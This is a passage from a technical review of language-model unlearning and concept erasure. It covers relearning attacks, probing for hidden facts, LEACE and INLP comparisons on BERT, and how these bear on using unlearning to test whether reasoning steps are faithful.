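Xu and colleagues also report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that was not catastrophic. A method that updates only the most influential weights lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. With a higher learning rate and unrelated text for the retraining, accuracy was 27.8% before retraining and 31.5% after. But the retraining data included none of the forget set, and in their main experiments a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance. The edits also lowered accuracy on the retain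 set by 10 to 14 points, which is a lot of damage for a result outside the catastrophic category.

### Methods that resist relearning

The 88% figure no longer reflects what newer unlearning methods can do. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to the questions in the forget set. It minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and, unlike the KL divergence, has an upper limit. Early in training, when the model still gives the refusal almost no probability, this loss produces only small updates, which protects the model's other abilities.

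Singh and colleagues tested unlearning on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all of many paraphrases of the question, with and without other answered questions placed before them. For one model unlearned with RMU, accuracy on the forget set was 43 points higher under this measure than with a single wording of each question. FUR's efficacy score also relies on a single wording.

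The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions that Llama-3.2-3B could answer in at least one form. The original model could answer 76%. Each method ran for 200 updates unless the table gives another number.

| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 40 | 51 |
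| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 updates | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn became resistant to related facts only after twice as much unlearning, though the shorter run had already reduced the score to zero. Singh and colleagues also tried a design close to that of Deeb and Roger, retraining on the forget questions from two topics and testing the other three. The model recovered 3 of 60 held-out answers after 200 updates, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. At the original model's rate of 76%, it would have known about 46 of the 60, so it recovered roughly a fifth of that number.

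This is much better than the methods of 2024, but it does not show that the other answers are gone, because a refusal that the model has learned very firmly would also survive retraining. Storing the model's weights with fewer digits, which can bring back knowledge after other kinds of unlearning, recovered nothing here, which is some evidence against a shallow refusal.

JensUn would also be an awkward replacement for NPO in a faithfulness test. A model trained to say "No idea" might change its answer letter because it has learned to refuse, even if the erased step had played no part in its original answer. When Singh and colleagues asked about related facts that the model was supposed to keep, 4.2% of its replies were refusals or broken text. For questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland, the figure was 9.0%.

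Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason that relearning is usually so easy. They took Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and ranked the directions in them by how much the activations vary. Ordinary unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few directions with the most variation. Many texts share these directions, and retraining on similar text often reversed more than 90% of the movement along them. Their approximate analysis gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ as

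$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5% along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the others. They combined this with an earlier technique that filters the weight updates in a similar way, and tested the result with Deeb and Roger's design. On the historical dates, where the original model scored 68.4%, RMU alone reduced accuracy to 33.0% and retraining restored it to 64.3%. The best combined method reduced accuracy to 31.7%, and retraining raised it only to 33.7%. Another combination, built on a method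 that alters the outputs of the MLP blocks, reduced accuracy to 25.9%, and retraining raised it to 30.9%. This combination lowered the MMLU score by only 1.3 points.

These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the study focuses on relearning, so a model might still produce the facts under other tests. FUR's loss has no comparable protection. It could in principle use one of these methods, but researchers would first have to show that the method works on a single sentence.

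### Reading facts from internal states

Unlike retraining, probing leaves the unlearned weights unchanged and looks for the fact in the activations. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) attached a new output layer to each layer of an unlearned model in turn, trained it to write the answers to part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. Earlier probes in unlearning research mostly chose among given options, whereas this one has to generate the answer.

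One question, based on a set of news articles, was in which year the entertainer Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 produced 2005. Two other unlearning methods also left a wrong year in the output and the right one at layer 28. The model's final layer is number 31, so the year was hidden from the output very late, after layer 28. This is only one example, but across three benchmarks Reisizadeh and colleagues found substantial leakage of this kind in models that had passed the usual checks on their output.

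They also proved that such a gap is possible in principle. A language model multiplies its last activation by a matrix $W$ to get the raw score of every token. Suppose there is a direction $v$ for which

$$Wv = \lambda\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\lambda$ is any number. Moving the activation along $v$ then raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount. The conversion to probabilities cancels a shift that all tokens share, so the output stays exactly the same. A fact encoded along $v$ is fully present in the activation and invisible in the answer. If the equation holds only approximately, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for each token, the information that reaches the output is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

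The theorem proves only that an unlearning method could work this way. FUR never changes $W$, because it updates only one matrix inside each layer, but it could still hide a fact by moving the fact's trace into a direction that $W$ already ignores. The probe's training used answers from the forget set, so it may have learned to rely on traces that the model itself never used.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured something less specific. They asked whether a model's activations reveal that a text belonged to the forget set. Let $Y$ be that yes-or-no label, $B$ the original model's activations and $U$ the unlearned model's. The information about $Y$ in the unlearned model splits into two parts:

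$$I(Y;U) = I_{\text{unique}}^{U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

The shared part is information found in the activations of both the original model and the unlearned one. Goel and colleagues treat it as knowledge that survived unlearning. They estimated it by training a simple classifier on each model's final layer and requiring the two classifiers to agree.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. After unlearning, 8-billion-parameter Llama, 9-billion Gemma and 7-billion Qwen models trained on TOFU's invented authors retained between 0.07 and 0.45 bits, with NPO leaving 0.23 to 0.28. Models retrained without the forget set had 0.002 or 0.003 bits, so the measure passes a control that many others lack. The results also correlated with how easily retraining restored the unlearned behaviour. But recognizing a text is different from recalling its content, and a model might identify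 a question about an invented author as familiar without being able to name the language she writes in.

A third approach puts the missing features back. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features of which only a few are active at a time. They tested image classifiers and no language models. After a classifier had unlearned a class such as birds, they found the features tied to that class and moved them towards their values in the original model:

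$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

This restored much of the classifier's ability to recognize the class for most of the 12 unlearning methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that those methods suppress knowledge of the class rather than delete it.

Their own control makes that conclusion doubtful. They also retrained a classifier on everything except the bird pictures, starting from a network pretrained on a large image collection. It recognized no birds at first, but after restoration it recognized between 95.7% and 99.6% of them, depending on the layer. They take this as a sign that features from pretraining persist. The procedure also copies information from a model that knows the class, and the factor of 10 pushes the features far beyond their original values. Successful restoration therefore cannot show what unlearning left behind, because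 it works as well on a classifier that never trained on the class in the final stage as on one that unlearned it.

### What this means for a changed answer

A faithfulness test needs less than Deeb and Roger's definition requires. The step's content must be unavailable while the altered model chooses its answer letter, but it does not matter whether later training could restore it.

Suppose unlearning the remark about rapping changes the answer from (B) to (A), and a little retraining on other facts about musicians changes it back to (B). The weights must have kept some information about Eminem's profession after the unlearning. But the model answered (A) before the retraining. If it could not use the fact at that point, the changed answer is still evidence that the original model had used it. Canby and colleagues' argument about concept removal also applies here.

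Xu and colleagues provide some support for the distinction between stored and available knowledge. They took models whose performance had collapsed but could still recover, and tried several ways of bringing the knowledge back with little or no change to the weights, including worked examples in the prompt. Only further training worked, so the knowledge was recoverable but the models could not use it to answer before that training.

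Hiding a fact becomes a problem for the test when it happens near the output, because the model may still retrieve the fact and reason with it as before, while the edit affects only the last stage. The table lists the possibilities, assuming that unlearning did no other damage.

| State of the fact after unlearning | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The weights no longer contain it | The model had used the fact | The model had not needed the fact |
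| The weights contain it, but the model cannot retrieve it for this question | The model had used the fact | The model had not needed the fact |
| The model still uses it, and only the wording of the step is less likely | The edit must also have affected something else | Nothing follows about the fact |
| The model still uses it, and the edit shifts the answer letters directly | The change says nothing about the fact | Nothing follows about the fact |

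Relearning is a poor way to tell these cases apart, because the knowledge would return in all of them except the first. Probing at different depths could do better. For the Eminem question, researchers could train a probe on other questions to read the model's preferred option from its middle layers, then apply it to the altered model. If the probe still read (B) while the model answered (A), the edit would have acted after those layers, as it seems to have done with the year of the stag party. If the probe no longer read (B), loss of the fact would be a better explanation, though damage to some other early computation would give the same result.

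Another check would freeze half the network, as Deeb and Roger did in their experiment with birthdays. Researchers could run FUR once updating only the lower half of the layers and once updating only the last few. If updating only the last few layers changed almost as many answers, most of FUR's changed answers would not require the loss of anything stored in earlier layers. The result would need careful interpretation because the upper layers may also store some facts.

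The altered models wrote new reasoning, which is some evidence against purely late suppression, since an edit that changed only the choice of answer letter would have left the old argument in place. The evidence is weak, because Tutek and colleagues examined only selected cases and unlearning irrelevant text also changes the reasoning.

Relearning could also be the second half of the experiment. If unlearning the step changes (B) to (A), and relearning the same content in different words changes it back, the answer has changed with the fact in both directions. But retraining may only repair general damage. Retraining on an unrelated sentence of similar length would test this, because the answer should stay at (A) if it depends on the fact.

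When the answer stays the same after unlearning, a relearning test adds little information. Recovering the knowledge would confirm that the erasure was partial, which the efficacy scores already suggest for many steps.

### One sentence and whole topics

None of these studies examined a model edited with FUR, which makes five updates on one sentence. They examined much larger edits. Deeb and Roger unlearned nearly 800 facts at a time, and Singh and colleagues unlearned 100 questions, each in several wordings, over 200 or 400 updates.

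FUR's edits are smaller than those in the relearning studies, which could make them easier or harder to reverse. A small edit has less chance to remove anything, and the results from Yi-6B suggest that mild unlearning can lower accuracy while barely changing the activations. On that evidence, FUR's edits should be even easier to reverse. But retraining on some facts recovers others by undoing a general suppression of them, and five updates on a sentence about Eminem are unlikely to create one. Retraining on facts about other musicians might therefore fail to bring the sentence back even if the model still contains the fact.

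Deeb and Roger's design cannot be applied directly to FUR, because it needs many independent facts that the model has unlearned together. A version for reasoning steps might unlearn one sentence from each of 100 unrelated questions in a single model, retrain on 80 of them, and test whether the direct answers to the other 20 return to what they were before unlearning. Answers might also return because retraining repairs general damage, so researchers would need a control model that had unlearned 100 irrelevant sentences and gone through the same retraining. Even then, the combined edit would be far larger than any FUR makes, and knowledge that survived it might be hidden in a different way than knowledge that survives one of FUR's edits.

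## What concept removal from activations has already shown

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT several years before FUR, relies on the same inference. It deletes a property from the activations instead of the weights, and it can fail in the same ways.

Activations are easier to study than weights. BERT's activation for each word is a list of 768 numbers, so deleting a concept can be described geometrically, and researchers have compared several deletion methods on the same task, with very different results. In the original experiment, deleting syntactic dependency labels (whether a word is a subject, an object and so on) cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 percentage points, while a later, more precise deletion cut it by 7.

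### Three ways to delete a property

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) illustrates deletion with four points on a plane. The points can stand for four words, each with an activation of only two numbers. The first number is 1 for a common word and −1 for a rare one. The second is the first plus 1 for a noun, or the first minus 1 for a verb. The aim is to delete the difference between nouns and verbs but keep everything else, including how common a word is.

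Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to separate, for example, nouns from verbs. If the activations were points on a plane, the classifier would be a straight line with nouns on one side and verbs on the other. INLP then flattens all the points onto that line, so that this classifier can no longer tell them apart. It trains a new classifier on the flattened points and repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

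In the example, the best line runs diagonally through the origin. After flattening, the points lie along this line in the order rare verb, rare noun, common verb, common noun. A new classifier can still get three of the four right, so INLP flattens again. This removes the only remaining direction, so all four points land on (0, 0) and the difference between common and rare words disappears too.

Mean projection needs only one step. It finds the average noun, at (0, 1), and the average verb, at (0, −1), then removes the direction that connects them. That direction is vertical, so every point's second coordinate becomes 0. The common noun and the common verb both land on (1, 0), and the two rare words land on (−1, 0). For a property with more than two values, the method removes one direction per value.

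LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also moves the points vertically, but only as far as needed to erase the concept. The second number partly reflects how common the word is, and LEACE keeps that part. The two common words move to their midpoint, (1, 1), and the two rare words move to theirs, (−1, −1).

| Word | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
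| Common noun | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Common verb | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Rare noun | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Rare verb | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared distance moved | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The general formula for LEACE is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

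Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so two rounds of INLP don't erase everything. But INLP often needs dozens of rounds, and each one can remove unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. A single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

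### What LEACE guarantees

After LEACE, nouns and verbs have the same average activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid \text{noun}] = \mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid \text{verb}]$$

Belrose and colleagues proved that these averages are equal if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best predictor that always gives the same output. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers. Mean projection gives this guarantee for a property with two values. LEACE also gives it, and no other linear edit that does so changes the activations less.

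The guarantee applies only to averages over the data used to fit the eraser. For example, eight words might lie on a line, with one common noun at 3, three common verbs at 2, three rare nouns at 1 and one rare verb at 0. Nouns and verbs both average 1.5, so a standard classifier such as logistic regression learns nothing from a word's position. But among the common words, position separates nouns from verbs perfectly. Even across all eight words, a rule that calls everything below 1.5 a noun and everything above it a verb gets six right.

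He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found that information erased from real image models' embeddings could still be detected within groups. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from chest X-ray embeddings, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A faithfulness test examines one question at a time, so a property that is hidden on average across a dataset may still be readable for the question being tested.

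Information that a nonlinear network can still recover is a bigger problem, because the layers after the deletion are nonlinear. If half the nouns sit at −1, the other half at 1 and all the verbs at 0, nouns and verbs have the same average, but a network can still tell them apart by their distance from zero. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

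Later layers can also rebuild a property that was removed from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues deleted information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained probes on the layers above it. Those probes came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. Scrubbing with SAL, an older method that gives the same linear guarantee but disturbs the activations more, raised the loss to 3.24. They concluded that SAL alone would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

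Even LEACE may have overstated how much some models rely on part-of-speech information. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs. Losing part-of-speech information should not by itself make a model worse than that baseline, so the altered activations must also have led these models to make confident wrong predictions.

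### How the method changed the result

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiment with all three methods. They kept the original control of deleting random directions, which should do less harm than deleting a property that BERT uses.

BERT originally predicted 94.12% of the words correctly, a high figure because each word was visible in the input. Each cell gives the accuracy after deleting the property, followed by the accuracy after deleting random directions instead.

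| Method | Dependency labels | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, rerun | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the rerun with INLP, BERT scored 4.67% after deletion of random directions and 8.74% after deletion of dependency labels. Random deletion did more harm, so the experiment gives no evidence that BERT used the labels. With LEACE, deleting the labels did more harm, as expected if BERT uses them, with a score of 86.82% against 93.71% after random deletion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that LEACE and mean projection remove the property more precisely than INLP.

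The reversed order in the INLP rerun probably arose because the control removed much more than the INLP deletion it was supposed to match, rather than because the removal was imprecise. The control deleted 779 random directions, but BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so it almost certainly deleted everything. Its 4.67% accuracy supports this, because Elazar and colleagues got exactly the same accuracy in another run where, by their account, all information had gone. INLP's directions, by contrast, overlap a good deal. In the version of the rerun that hides the word from BERT, deleting 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The INLP result still reveals little about dependency labels, because a model that gets 9% of words right is too badly damaged.

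The control for LEACE changes the activations too little. For dependency labels, it deletes 41 random directions, at least as many as LEACE removes, but the directions LEACE targets carry more of the activation. With the word hidden, the cosine similarity between the original and altered activations was 0.97 after random deletion and 0.89 after LEACE (1 would mean no change in direction). Some of LEACE's extra effect could therefore come from making a larger change. A control that changed the activations by the same amount would be a fairer comparison.

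The two precise methods also produced effects of different sizes. Deleting dependency labels lowered BERT's score by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. The larger drop may include more collateral damage, or the smaller one may reflect information that LEACE left behind. On held-out text, linear probes could still identify 14.3% of the dependency labels after either method, compared with 11.4% from always guessing the most common label. These results come from single runs on one small model, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated runs looked similar.

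The choice of method can also change where a model seems to use a property. When Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, but they subtracted the effect of random deletion and found the largest effect at layer 11, as with LEACE. The two studies used slightly different sets of labels, so the agreement could be a coincidence. If it isn't, a good control can correct for some of the damage from a crude deletion, which is encouraging for FUR.

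### When deletion removes too little

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried amnesic probing on a task where they knew which information mattered. Models had to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun replaced. "I saw a poodle" implies "I saw a dog", but "I did not see a poodle" does not imply "I did not see a dog". The correct answer depends only on how the two nouns are related and whether the rest of the sentence reverses the direction of the inference.

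One model, a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), answered 79.8% of these questions correctly. When INLP removed either feature, linear probes for it fell close to chance, but the model's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Removing both features changed it by 0.3 points. Removing information about the correct answer, which probes could read from the activations, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Only one of the five models lost much accuracy when INLP removed this information (16.5 points).

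If removing information from a model's activations doesn't change its output, the usual inference is that the model did not use that information. Here, that would imply that most of these models produced their answers without using the information about the answer in their activations. Rozanova and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of directions removed from a very large space. The part of the network that turns the activation into an answer could also be nonlinear, and so may use information that linear probes cannot detect. Removing so few random directions had no effect either, so random deletion was not a useful control.

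They also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions the probes had found and deleting the rest. This "mnestic" version matched their expectations better and distinguished more clearly between the models. But it tests whether those directions are enough for the task, while deletion tests whether the model can do without them.

### Putting the information back

Elazar and colleagues added a second control to detect deletions that remove too much information. They attached the correct label to each altered activation as a vector of 32 numbers and trained the final prediction layers to use it. Accuracy should recover if the deletion removed only the property, but not fully if it also removed other information, which the label cannot replace.

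In the rerun, accuracy for dependency labels returned to 87.1% after INLP, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. INLP had evidently removed something that the labels could not restore. For broad parts of speech, where INLP deletes far fewer directions, accuracy returned to between 96% and 97% after all three methods.

Most of these scores are higher than BERT's original 94.1%, so the control does more than restore what was lost. Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels to intact activations also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to alter the prediction layers to attach the labels, and this change alone lowered accuracy after LEACE from 86.8% to 0.1%, so much of the later recovery must come from retraining those layers. Retraining them with shuffled labels would show how much the correct labels contribute.

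### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues measured directly how well the deletions worked, instead of inferring it from the model's later behavior. They gave BERT sentences with a hidden verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and compared the probabilities of "lock" and "locks". The correct form depends on the singular subject, "boy", and not on the nearby plural noun, "keys". A good intervention changes what the activation encodes about the subject without changing what it encodes about "keys".

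They read both properties with validation probes, which they trained on different sentences from those used to build the interventions. Completeness measures how close the probe's output comes to what a perfect intervention would produce. A perfect deletion should leave the probe undecided, giving equal probability to each of the $k$ possible values:

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, \text{uniform})$$

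Here $\hat P$ is the probe's output after the intervention, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, the distance is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4.

Selectivity compares the probe's output for the other property before and after:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})$$

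where $m$ is the largest distance possible from the original output. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is about 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$, which here is about 0.53.

The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE is another linear deletion method. AlterRep and the three gradient-based methods replace the subject's number with the opposite value.

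| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replaces | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-based (three versions) | Replaces | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

Strengthening an intervention generally raised completeness but lowered selectivity. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was in the last three. Deletion was the least reliable in nearly every layer.

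AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so classifier quality cannot explain the gap between them. INLP projects each activation onto the boundary between singular and plural, whereas AlterRep moves it to the other side. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is deletion. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence with an ordinary activation, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so deletion produces activations that did not occur in training for either the probe or BERT.

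The completeness scores for deletion may therefore be too low. About 70% of the subjects in the data are singular. If deletion removed all information about number and the probe predicted from that proportion alone, completeness would be only 0.60. The observed scores are even lower, so this imbalance can't explain the whole shortfall. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection, which might have scored better than INLP.

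They did not train the validation probes on altered activations, consistent with their view that what matters is what the existing model already uses. A probe trained that way might learn to use traces of the removed concept that BERT itself cannot use.

### Replacing instead of erasing

Another advantage of replacement over deletion is that researchers can predict the mistake it should cause. If BERT uses the subject's number, making "boy" plural in its activations should lead it to choose "lock". With AlterRep, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time at most settings. General damage would more likely have made it choose between the two forms at random.

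Activation patching takes the replacement value from a real input. A researcher runs the model on one sentence, copies part of its activation into a run on another, and checks whether the output moves towards that of the first sentence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey it alongside amnesic probing in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and note that it tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching cannot show that the model needed that information.

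### Which controls carry over to weights

FUR already has a control similar to random deletion, which is to unlearn an irrelevant step. The BERT experiments show that matching the control to the real intervention matters a lot. Deleting an equal number of random directions was too harsh a control for INLP and too gentle for LEACE. FUR changes weight matrices without deleting a set of directions, so its control would have to match something else, such as the size of the weight change. Random weight changes of the same size would be closest to the BERT control, but they might have as little effect as deleting a few random directions. Unlearning real but irrelevant text is probably a harder test than making random changes.

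Restoration is easier with a language model, because the missing fact can go into the prompt without any retraining. Suppose unlearning changes the answer about Eminem from (B) to (A). Researchers could tell the altered model that he is a skilled rapper and ask again. A return to (B) would be consistent with the loss of that fact, but the sentence might push any model towards (B), even one that had never relied on that fact. Researchers should therefore also give the sentence to models whose answers changed after they unlearned irrelevant text. If those models return to (B) just as often, researchers can't learn anything about the original step from the restoration.

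The counterpart of replacement would be to train the weights on a different fact. This could support a finding from erasure but could not take its place. If a question has four answer options, we could predict from the new fact which of the other three the model should choose, while an accidental change would often land on one of the remaining two. This check isn't possible for the Eminem question, which has only two options. A reasoning step also has no obvious opposite, unlike a singular noun. And the new fact might steer the answer even if the model had never used the old one. Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning has the same weakness.

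Canby and colleagues' objection to deletion may be weaker for facts. Every English noun has a grammatical number, but a model often processes the name of a person whose profession it has no information about. An ideal erasure would leave the model treating Eminem's name like one of those, which is a normal state for a language model. FUR's loss isn't designed to produce that state, since it only makes certain words less likely.

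LEACE's guarantee does not transfer to unlearning a fact. LEACE needs many labelled examples from fixed classes, such as nouns and verbs, so that it can make the classes' average activations equal. A single sentence about Eminem does not provide such classes. There is also no known formula for the smallest change to a model's weights that removes a fact.

Measuring completeness and selectivity with probes is also harder after unlearning. When researchers delete a property from one layer, the layers below it stay the same, so they can still use a probe trained on the original activations to look for the property. FUR changes a matrix in every layer, so such a probe might fail either because the model no longer encodes the fact or because it encodes it differently. A new probe trained on the altered model avoids this ambiguity but may detect traces the model doesn't use.

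Editing the activations changes one layer during one run, so later layers may supply the fact again from their own weights. FUR alters every layer at once, which should make this less likely. But its changes apply to every question the model receives, while an activation edit affects only the question it is made for.

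## When the answer is reached by another route

Suppose Llama-3-8B did use the remark about rapping to answer (B), and unlearning erased the remark completely. The altered model may still answer (B) if it can reach that answer another way, and FUR would then miss a faithful step. A better unlearning method would not correct this error, because the erasure was already complete.

The other way could be deduction, for example from the age of Olympiad contestants.

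A model may also store the same fact more than once. Its training data probably included many wordings of the fact that Eminem is a rapper, and the model may have learned a list of famous rappers separately from its facts about him. FUR trains against one wording and changes one matrix in each layer, so a copy that the model reaches through other words could survive. Anything stored in the attention weights could also survive, because FUR doesn't change them.

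Another part of the network may also compensate for the damaged part while the model runs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect. When they disabled one attention layer of a model that was recalling facts, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and found similar repair across several model families. The repair was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the disabled head's original effect.

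Those experiments disabled one component and left the rest intact. FUR alters every layer slightly, so it may leave fewer undamaged components to compensate. How much self-repair happens after FUR is unknown.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied deduction with invented families. Suppose a model knows that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that her husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. If it unlearns only the first fact, the other two still lead back to it through a rule:

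$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

Here $X$ is Camila, $Y$ is Wyatt and $Z$ is Xavier. The rule can fail, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but it usually gives the right answer.

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when nobody can deduce it from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed and $R$ the set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them when the rules are applied repeatedly. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

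$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

In the example, removing the target and either of the other two facts is enough to prevent the model from deducing the target. If the model also knew that Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and that Nora's mother is Camila, it could deduce the target by a second rule, and unlearning would have to remove one of those two facts as well. In the study's data, deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

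Wu and colleagues scored each method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the method removed. Several sets of facts may be sufficient, so they used whichever set the method had covered best. A method that removed only the fact about Camila's child would have a recall of one half in the three-fact example. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

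The researchers trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then unlearned 55 of the relationships one at a time. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. With Llama-3-8B, NPO had an average recall of 0.44 when accuracy was at least 0.8. Pushing recall to 0.8 lowered its accuracy to 0.74, so removing one fact properly also removed about a quarter of the unrelated ones. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of unrelated facts.

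Unlearning did the most damage to facts closely related to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two larger models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the other family relationships.

These results show that supporting facts often survive unlearning, but not that a model would use them. Wu and colleagues themselves applied the rules to the list of surviving facts. For FUR to miss a faithful step, the altered model would have to make the deduction itself while choosing an answer letter, without writing out any reasoning.

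### Unlearning real facts

Real facts support one another more loosely than family relationships do. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used 200 facts that each of two models knew from pretraining. (Reisizadeh and colleagues' probing study has the same main title.) After unlearning, they collected related facts that the model still held with some confidence, in chains of up to three links. Another language model then rated how easily it could infer the unlearned fact from them.

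In one case, unlearning made a model much less certain that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still held that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge could infer the lost fact from these two claims. Counting such support reduced the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half.

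In the setting closest to FUR, which applied NPO to plain sentences and trained all the weights, Llama-3-8B kept 89% of the supporting facts. More generally, when unlearning preserved at least 80% of the knowledge around a target, most of the support for the target survived too. This is a problem for FUR because it requires high specificity and so favours mild edits, which leave other routes to the answer open. As in the family study, though, a judge outside the altered model made the inference, and it may be better at such inferences than the altered model is.

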